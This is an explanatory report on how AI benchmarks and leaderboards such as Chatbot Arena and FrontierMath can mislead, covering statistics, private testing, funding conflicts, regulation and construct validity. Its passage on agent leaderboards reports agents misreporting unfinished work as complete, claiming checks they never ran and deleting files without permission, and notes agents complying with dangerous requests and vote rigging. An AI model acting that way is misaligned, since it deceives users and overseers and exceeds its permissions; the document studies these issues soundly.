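The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Each of the joint leaders came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. The test could not rank the 13 entries in its top group. Xu and colleagues examined 14 benchmarks and found more than one model in the top group on 12 of them.

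To check the correction, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Keeping the questions secret would not remove this inflation, because it comes from chance rather than cheating. Adding more tasks would reduce it, but only slowly.

### Diverse tests make rankings less stable

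Even with unlimited questions, an average can be fragile if the tests disagree about which models are good. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. Some benchmarks average the scores, as the Open LLM Leaderboard did. Others, including HELM, use only each test's ranking and count how often one model beats another.

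Counting wins has a known flaw, which a version of Zhang and Hardt's example with nine tests shows. Models X, Y and Z are already on the list, and then W joins:

| Number of tests | Order before W joins | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Before W joins, X and Y have ten wins each. Afterwards Y has 19 and X has 16, because Y beats W on every test and X beats it on only six. Y has moved ahead of X even though the order of X, Y and Z is unchanged on every test. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no reasonable way of combining rankings can always avoid such problems if voters may rank the candidates in any order. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) tries to avoid them by dropping the assumption that any order is possible, since the rankings from real tests may follow a pattern.

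Arrow's theorem does not cover averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured the stability of these averages directly. In seven benchmarks, they replaced part of the answer key for some tests with random answers. On average, this keeps the models in the same order on each test but narrows the gaps between them, so the test counts for less in the overall average. An algorithm searched for the mixture of random answers that changed the final ranking most. They also measured how diverse the tests were, on a scale from 0, where all the tests rank the models identically, to 1, where the rankings have nothing in common.

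The more diverse benchmarks tended to have less stable rankings. The first Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst mixture reversed 54% of all pairs among its top 100 models, with one model moving about 85 places. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and only 12% of its pairs changed places.

The search could randomise nearly all of a test's answer key, which almost removes the test, and no organiser would do that by accident. But the Open LLM Leaderboard was also unstable under milder changes: one model still moved about 45 places when at least half of every answer key had to stay intact. That limit is like letting each test's weight vary between a half and one, and organisers can easily disagree that much about a test's importance.

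The same problem arises within a single benchmark. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that model rankings varied substantially between the subjects within MMLU. MMLU's overall score therefore also depends on how many questions its creators happened to collect in each subject.

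## Leaderboards built from people's votes

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the website Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Unlike MMLU, which has set questions and an answer key, the site can compare models on requests that have no single right answer, such as drafting a complaint to a landlord. It later took the name LMArena, became a company in 2025 and is now called Arena. By June 2026 it had collected more than 82 million votes.

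### From a vote to a rating

The simplest ranking would list models by the share of votes they win, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would come out too high. Arena first used Elo, the chess system that adjusts two players' ratings after each game. It later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952, to get better statistical estimates, as *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) recounts. Bradley–Terry fits all the votes together, so their order does not matter. It gives each model a strength π, and the chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

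π_A / (π_A + π_B).

If A's strength is 16 and B's is 9, A should win 16 of every 25 votes, or 64%. Arena converts strengths to ratings on a chess-like scale, where an extra 400 points means ten times the strength. With ratings R_A and R_B, the same formula becomes

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.56), which is 64% again. A lead of 10 points gives only 51.4%, so two models 10 points apart are almost evenly matched in any single vote. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model would leave these percentages the same.

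A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A won 64 of 100 votes against model B, and B won 64 of 100 against model C. The program rates A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. A is then 200 points above C and should win 76% of votes against it, even though voters have never compared the two directly. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, since 200 models make 19,900 pairs.

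Rating models from votes on pairs assumes that one number can describe each model. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, no set of ratings can fit all three results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three further conditions. The battles must be an unbiased sample of each model's performance. Chains of battles must link all the models, because otherwise the votes can't be used to compare one group with another. The kind of request must also stay much the same, but on Arena the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

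Changes in the mix of requests matter most for retired models. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with one type of task dominating the first half and another the second. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first type but only 20% on the second. When D was retired halfway, it missed the later tasks, where it was stronger, and the final order of the models changed. The researchers invented these win rates, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but doesn't measure how much it has distorted Arena's.

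### What voters can judge

Voters can usually judge which of two drafts of an email to a colleague is better, but they often don't know the answer to a factual question they ask, so a confident mistake can win the vote. In July 2026 Arena reported that it had used AI search agents to check more than two million factual claims from models' answers. In ordinary chat, 87% of the claims were true, and the average answer made five. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because mistakes tend to cluster in answers to difficult questions.

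Arena found that a model's popularity with voters correlated only weakly with its factual score. People generally preferred Anthropic's models, for example, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate. Arena now offers a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, although readers have to switch it on. Ranking models on accuracy alone would make little sense, since a model that refused every question would never state anything false.

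The voters are also an unusual group. Singh and colleagues say that they lean towards software developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. At the time, the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so a law firm could learn little from the votes about how well models summarize long contracts.

### Correcting for length and style

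Voters favour long answers with tidy formatting. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, released a version of the ranking that corrects for this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. For each battle they record how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. They measure the difference in length as

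(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The program then estimates the effect of each style feature together with the models' ratings. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a lead of about 70 points, with answers that are always twice as long. If the program estimates that doubling an answer's length would by itself win 57% of votes, removing that effect reduces A's lead to about 21 points, or 53% of votes at equal length.

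Correcting for the length and formatting of responses moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered much more than formatting.

Li and colleagues warn that the correction can go too far. An answer to a reasoning problem may be long because it includes the steps, which also help make it correct. The program can measure how often long answers win, but not how much of their success comes from better content. Measuring that would take an experiment in which people compare answers that differ only in length or layout.

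### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models, and an experimental version tuned for conversation took second place on Chatbot Arena. The version that people could download was a different model, and it ranked much lower when LMArena tested it. Meta had described the ranked version as experimental in its announcement, but a developer who chose Llama 4 for its rank got a model that the voters had not rated.

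The leaderboard had no rule to guarantee that the model people voted on was the one they could use. Correcting for style or luck would not have solved this problem. The votes were real, and the ranked model may well have deserved its place.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested, by their count, 27 private variants on the site before the launch and had then published the score of one. The paper's conference abstract describes the same case without naming the company.

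### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

The study came largely from Cohere, a company whose models are on the leaderboard, with co-authors from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It began after Singh and colleagues noticed in late 2024 that one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in few battles. When they asked the organisers why, they learned that some companies were privately testing several variants.

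"The Leaderboard Illusion" examined 243 models from 42 developers, using records of about two million battles. The organisers had published most of these records. The published data left out private battles, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025. Their third source was 197,217 prompts that the site had sent to Cohere's models.

Private models appeared under code names, so the team asked each one who had made it. This method is imperfect because models sometimes name the wrong company. Besides Meta's 27 variants, the team found ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The team found no private models from academic laboratories.

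It then estimated how much of the site's data each group of developers had received, based on how many battles their models had fought:

| Developer or group | Estimated share of data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All closed models, including those two | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

A company receives more prompts if it has more variants on the site or if its models appear more often. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Closed models also stayed on the site longer. The team found that 80% of them had fallen out of use, compared with 88% of open-weight and 89% of fully open-source models. Of the 243 models, 205 had nearly or completely stopped appearing, but the organisers' public code listed only 47 as retired.

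To measure how useful Arena data is for training, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model. Each version got the same amount of training, but the share of data from Arena varied. They tested the versions on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. For each prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer between the version's and one from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training material from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
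|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Old prompts may help partly because people submit the same ones again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues read these results as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model fits its training material too closely and does worse on anything else. That is possible, but MMLU is a poor check because it consists of exam questions. A model could become much better at helping people with ordinary requests without scoring higher on exams. To distinguish overfitting from this kind of improvement, the team would have needed conversations from another chat service. The experiment does show that having plenty of Arena data gives a company an advantage on Arena-like prompts, whether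 or not the data improves its models for users elsewhere.

### How much the best of several variants gains

Private testing can raise a company's score even when all its variants are equally good, because luck inflates the highest score. This also happens on an ordinary leaderboard, but in private testing all the entries belong to one company and the public sees only the luckiest. With ten equally good variants, the highest rating will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high.

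The gain in rating points depends on the number of votes. The standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points if the model is evenly matched with opponents whose ratings are well established and no votes are ties. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
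|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance can explain the 17-point gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so voters may really have preferred one version to the other.

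The study's simulations suggest larger gains. According to its summary of findings, testing ten variants adds about 100 points, but according to the main text, testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This agrees well with the 14 points in the table, because ties make ratings less noisy and so reduce the gain. LMArena also notes that a released model keeps collecting votes, which reduces the effect of luck. If a model's first 3,000 votes made it look 10 points too strong, the excess would fall to 5 points after 3,000 more votes and to 1 point after 27,000 more. LMArena's argument about luck is therefore the stronger one, and the figure of 100 points is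 of little use for judging the real leaderboard.

But luck is only part of the gain. Companies normally test variants that differ, so they may find one that voters really do prefer, and new votes will not remove that advantage. LMArena considers this legitimate because, in its view, a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, and users benefit when that model is released. Singh and colleagues object that a rival with only one entry can't choose in this way, so a company whose models are weaker on average can still rank higher. A variant may also win votes for reasons that matter little in use, such as a chattier tone.

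Some of the factual disputes are smaller than they look. LMArena accused the study of understating open models' share of the data as 8.8%, and put the true figure at 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 83 open-weight models brings the total in the study's own figures to 38.6%, close to LMArena's. Both sides also agree that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. LMArena takes this as proof that the system worked, while Singh and colleagues are concerned that a company could publish the higher score and hide the other.

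LMArena is right that the 112% gain does not directly measure how people would vote, since a language model did the judging. The study's abstract specifies that the gain was on Arena-Hard, but its list of findings also includes a broader claim, untested on the live site, that training on the data can improve a model's ranking.

The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was secret. LMArena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, allowed any developer to submit as many variants as the system could handle, and had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. The earlier policy evidently hadn't made this clear, which would help explain why some laboratories didn't know they could.

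The remaining disagreement is mostly about fairness. The operators show the strongest models more often because visitors enjoy using them. They correct for this when calculating ratings, so appearing often does not by itself raise a model's score. It does gain the model more data, however, which volunteers provide. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time, and retire open and closed models at equal rates. These rules would make the contest more equal, but companies might stop testing early models there if every poor result became public.

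### How few votes can change the top rank

Even without private testing, the order at the top can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing a handful of votes could be enough to change which models are in the top k places, where k might be 1 or 5. Checking every possible set of votes would take too long, so the researchers look at pairs with one model inside the top group and one outside, and search for votes whose removal would make them trade places.

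Sensitivity to deleting a small share of votes is different from sampling error. Suppose model A won 50,500 of 100,000 votes against model B. A's lead is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But deleting 1,001 of A's wins, about 1% of the votes, would put B in front. With more votes and the same win rate, the standard error would shrink, but deleting A wins equal to about 1% of the votes would still reverse the ranking.

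The deleted votes are the ones whose removal does the most damage. Deleting the same number at random would hardly matter, so the finding is most worrying if somebody is choosing votes deliberately. Bradley–Terry calculates all the ratings together, so a model's place can depend even on votes between two other models. Singh and colleagues cite research in which attackers cheaply worked out which anonymous model had written an answer and then voted for their favourite. The site's defences against this include checks for automated visitors and a limit on votes from one internet address.

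In November 2025, Arena began to show a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, based on the margins of error. A model listed first might have a range from first to third. This helps readers avoid taking a two-point lead seriously, but it accounts only for sampling error, not deliberate manipulation.

### What Arena has changed

The operators kept several of their promises. They released their current ranking software in December 2025, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announced, and now keep a public list of retired models. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers who want a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, a requirement that would have covered the Llama 4 case. Arena removes the score if the model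 turns out to be different.

The policy still allows developers to test several variants in private and withdraw them, and only the system's capacity limits how many. Arena still gives developers the conversations from these tests so that they can improve their models. The policy has become vaguer about how often different models appear. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that new and leading models may appear more often than others. The later version mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

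Arena also produces some scores without new votes. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which uses a model trained on past votes to predict which answers people would prefer. Arena reports that AutoEval predicts text votes 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models. That makes it useful when votes are slow to arrive, but the model probably also learns voters' preference for long answers and their tendency to miss factual errors.

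### Ranking agents without votes

Votes on pairs of answers suit short conversations better than agents, which may work on a task for an hour. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks agents by what happens during people's own projects. The site assigns a model to each session at random, so differences in results should come from the models and not from who chose to use them. If users approve 70% of tasks with one model and 62% across all models, that model scores an improvement of eight percentage points.

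The first version averaged five such measures. Three came from users: whether they marked a task as successful, whether they praised or complained, and whether they accepted the agent's response to a correction. The other two recorded how quickly the agent recovered from command-line errors and whether it tried to use tools that did not exist. In one week the site handled 160,480 tasks, and writing code was the largest category.

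These measures can count unfinished work in an agent's favour. Arena noticed that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented it as complete, and a user who misses this may approve the work. The choice of measures also affects the order, as it does on leaderboards that average many tests. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), from November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 107 points overall, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads by eight points on task completion alone. Sonnet 5.5 is also cheaper, with a median cost per task of $8.38, compared with $33.11 for Fable 5.2.

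The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on October 8, 2026, measures behaviour that users may miss. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists its three signals as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. According to Arena, the index compares 27 models in 90,000 real sessions, and newer generations do better. Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol all did well, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

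Real sessions have an advantage over staged tests, in which a model may behave better because it suspects it is being tested. But 90,000 sessions come to only about 3,300 per model, so a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would probably not show up. The three signals also cover much less than "alignment" usually means, so a model could score well on all of them and still help someone commit fraud.

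Arena tested that sort of behaviour separately in December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models, in an environment cut off from the internet. Other models graded the results. On average the agents complied in about 15% of runs, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

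When Arena counted a request as successful if any of the five attempts worked, the average rose to 28.8%. It would have been about 56% if every run had an independent 15% chance, so the agents were partly consistent about which requests they refused. Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to test closed models next. The ranking uses a fixed set of requests and automatic graders, so it is much closer to an ordinary benchmark than to the voting site Arena started as.

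## Who runs evaluations and who pays for them

Arena's December safety test took 55,125 agent runs, which few university groups could pay for. Arena can, partly because it sells evaluations to AI developers, including ones it ranks. Most other evaluators also need money or early access to models from the developers.

| Organisation | What it produces | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers | Launch scores for their own models, and some tests of their own | Sales and investors |
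| University groups, such as Stanford's HELM team | New benchmarks, harnesses and studies of other people's tests | Research grants and gifts, some from industry |
| Epoch AI (non-profit) | FrontierMath, a capabilities index, data on the AI industry | Mainly one grant-maker, plus paid contracts |
| METR (non-profit) | Estimates of how long a task AI agents can finish, reviews of developers' risk reports | Donations |
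| Arena | Rankings from votes and from agents' work | Paid evaluations and investors |
| Scale AI | Private test sets and a ranking from votes | Sales of training data and related services |
| Artificial Analysis | The Intelligence Index | Subscriptions and private testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | The Inspect harness, tests of models before and after release | Taxes |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST | Guidance, tests of American and foreign models | Taxes |
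| EU AI Office | Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | The EU budget |

Developers do the most testing. They can run a model months before outsiders see it, and they decide which results to publish.

Governments fund the British and American institutes, so neither has to please customers. But both test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and a company that disliked the results could stop cooperating. METR also depends on companies' cooperation. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, but it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. The EU AI Office has a stronger position, because the AI Act allows it to demand access to a model and evaluate it.

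Scale AI has more obvious conflicts of interest. Its main business is preparing training data for the companies that build models, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it. Three months later it launched SEAL Showdown, a rival to Arena that ranks its customers' models alongside those of Meta, its largest shareholder. SEAL Showdown can also rank models separately by voters' region, profession and age. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid but get free use of models that normally cost hundreds of dollars a month. The ranking may well represent ordinary users better than Arena's does.

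### Arena becomes a company

When the Berkeley researchers announced in April 2025 that they were forming a company, LMArena said it had not "fully worked out the business model". Charging developers for evaluations was one option, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. In September the company began charging developers through a service called AI Evaluations.

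| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion | no product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | | | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

LMArena did not give a valuation when it announced the January investment. The valuation comes from SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), and the October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

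Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate, so $100 million means about $8 million a month. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's chief executive acknowledges this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. Revenue could fall quickly if a few large developers moved this testing in-house, which gives Arena a strong reason to keep them happy.

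LMArena sells evaluations to developers of models and to businesses that use them. A customer gets a detailed analysis of how people responded to the model, a sample of the underlying feedback so that it can check the analysis, and an agreed delivery date. A developer can find out before a launch which version people prefer and for what kinds of request. OpenAI used Arena to collect feedback on GPT-5 before its release, according to SiliconANGLE. An insurance company might instead want to know which existing model would suit its help desk.

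The volunteers who vote on the site supply much of what Arena sells. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Unreleased models could appear in up to 80% of battles, though the real share may be far lower. Arena describes this arrangement in its *FAQ* as a form of openness, since companies would otherwise test their variants privately. Visitors also get to use good models for free.

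In response to the charge of dependence, Arena has promised to evaluate all models by the same method, to reserve a "sizable portion" of its testing for public and open-source models, and to keep publishing important datasets. It offers flexible prices to non-profits and developers of open-weight models. Under the April policy, Arena also will not pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and will publish the score. So a customer can't pay to suppress a bad result for a model it has released, although it can still withdraw an unreleased one.

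These rules deal fairly well with outright favours. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so a researcher who thinks a customer's rating is oddly high can at least look for the reason. But a small bias could go unnoticed in the data Arena doesn't publish.

The paid service would create a conflict even if Arena counted every vote honestly. Developers who buy it learn what Arena's voters like, and the same voters then decide how their models rank. The service might improve the models, but a high rank would also partly reflect who had bought it. Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led Arena's October round, had also invested earlier in companies that Arena ranks, Khosla in OpenAI and Lightspeed in Anthropic. There is no evidence that either has tried to influence a ranking.

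### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. Epoch had asked for permission before the announcement but did not get it until shortly before December 20, when OpenAI presented its model o3. OpenAI's marketing for o3 featured a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%.

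Epoch then revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, but still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. According to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they did not know of OpenAI's role, and most believed only Epoch would use their work.

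In January 2025, after the post drew attention to the arrangement, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out its terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a holdout set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. Models from Google and Anthropic were therefore tested on problems that a competitor owned and could study.

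Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it trained on them. But access could still have helped OpenAI, because staff who can read a test can see which branches of mathematics their model is weak in and look for practice material on those. Epoch could not verify the 25.2% when OpenAI announced it because the holdout set did not exist yet. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different selection of problems for its own test, so the lower score is not evidence of cheating.

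A holdout set of 50 problems can reveal only a large unfair advantage. Suppose a model with no inside knowledge would solve 60% of the 250 problems OpenAI can see in full and 60% of the 50 it can't. The two scores would have standard errors of 3.1 and 6.9 points, and the gap between them would have a standard error of 7.6 points. OpenAI's access would have to raise the first score by about 15 points, or two standard errors, before the comparison gave clear evidence of an advantage.

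Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make both public. It now discloses on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Epoch also publishes a list of its donors and clients. Donations with stated amounts total about $50 million, roughly 96% of it from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, METR, the EU AI Office and the British government. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing projects, but it doesn't publish what each client pays, so readers can't judge how much it depends on OpenAI. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

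Keeping a test secret also means that few people can look for mistakes in it. In May 2026, a year and a half after FrontierMath's launch, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Epoch lists OpenAI as a 2026 client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit".

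*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects to private tests because one owner controls who may take the test, how it changes and how it is scored. The paper proposes a shared exam called PeerBench. Contributors write secret questions and publish a hash of each test, a short code computed from the file that lets others detect any later change. Models take the test in a sealed environment. After each round, the organisers replace some of the questions and can release the old ones for inspection. Contributors whose questions prove poor lose influence over the scores.

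The hash would stop an organiser from secretly swapping questions after seeing the results. It wouldn't reveal whether a contributor had sold the questions to a developer beforehand, though the threat of losing influence might discourage that. The proposal also compares its aims to the oversight that agencies such as Moody's provide in financial markets. Moody's is an awkward example because bond issuers pay it to rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis it gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

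### What evaluations cost

In April 2025, Artificial Analysis told TechCrunch that it had spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 through seven benchmarks, compared with $109 for the older GPT-4o. Testing o1 cost more mainly because it reasons at length before it answers, so it produced about eight times as much text. OpenAI also charged more for each token.

Agents can cost even more to evaluate, since they may take dozens of steps on a single task. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or just under $2 each, but harder tasks are far more expensive. Epoch's Erdős test allows up to $300 a problem, so one pass can cost up to $20,400. Running it five times, as Princeton did to test agents' consistency, would cost up to $102,000 for a single model. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing alone, enough for about 29 passes at the full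 budget.

Developers can afford much more than this. Wohnig and colleagues cite reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Such scores may be real, but a university group can't afford to repeat the runs to check them.

Writing the questions also costs money. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions, an average of $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the final test. Well-known organisers can attract some experts at no cost by offering co-authorship.

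These prices mostly exclude university groups, journalists, small companies and researchers in poorer countries. They can still test older or smaller models cheaply or run a frontier model on a few dozen items, but with so few items the margin of error is often wider than the differences they want to measure. Free credits from developers help, although an evaluator who relies on them may hesitate to publish results that would annoy the donor. PeerBench would charge every team for the computing its test used, which Wohnig and colleagues describe as equal access for small and large laboratories, although a $20,000 fee is trivial for Google and could use up a doctoral student's research budget.

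### Evaluation in law and policy

A company can usually choose whether to let outsiders test its model, but European law now limits that choice for the largest models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure the developer can estimate before training. The developer must then evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin fining companies that break these rules in August 2026, by up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

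The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains in more detail how a company can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter requires companies to assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, tasks for agents, adversarial testing and uplift studies. Companies must try hard enough to bring out what a model can do, so a low score from a careless prompt is not sufficient. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed,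 or unless they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable.

The code lets companies define their own levels of acceptable risk, which the AI Office can challenge. It doesn't name a required benchmark or a score that makes a model too dangerous to release. This is sensible, because if the Commission had written GPQA Diamond into the code in 2025, the law would already depend on a saturated test. But two companies can assess the same danger with different questions, tools and time limits, and an official who reads both reports may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator matters more while few organisations have the skills, money and security to do the work.

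In the United States, the arrangement rests on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House announced deadlines for implementing the accord on December 3. It said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

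The auditors are therefore due to start a month before the standards they might audit against. The deadlines also do not specify what an audit will involve. An auditor could read documents and confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures, which accounting firms already know how to do in other industries. Or it could test the models itself, which takes machine-learning staff, a large computing budget and access to unreleased systems. A document review could confirm that a company followed its procedures but miss that its tests were too easy.

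The companies will choose their auditors, as bond issuers choose a rating agency. Since 2002, American law has barred accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. A similar rule for AI auditors would exclude some of the people who know most about testing AI. Epoch AI, for example, has done paid work for four of the six companies, counting xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

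## Whether a score measures the ability it is named after

Even an auditor with a large budget and full access to a model can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct score. If the model gets 95% on a test of mathematical reasoning, the auditor knows how it did on those questions, but not whether it reasons well about other problems or whether an insurer should let it set prices. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports such broader claims. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s to test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. A benchmark can lack construct validity even if every answer in the key is right and no model was trained on the questions.

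### From word problems to reasoning

GSM8K, one of the tests on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, consists of school word problems. For example, a model might have to work out how many rolls are left after a baker makes three trays of 12, sells 20 and gives away 4. Bean and colleagues, the Oxford-led team that reviewed 445 benchmark papers, use GSM8K as their worked example. The ability it is meant to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving word problems, and the metric is exact match. A model gets a point if its final number matches the answer key, which is 12 for the baker problem. People then treat the total as a sign of how well the model reasons.

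The GSM8K paper attributes the difficulty of its problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a score mixes the two abilities. A model might get the baker's rolls wrong because it misunderstood "gives away" or because it lost track of the steps, and either mistake lowers the score by the same amount. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling how much of each skill every problem requires. The problems also require only basic arithmetic, so they may represent school word problems well but mathematics as a whole poorly. Psychologists use the term content validity for how well a test's questions cover the ability it is meant to measure.

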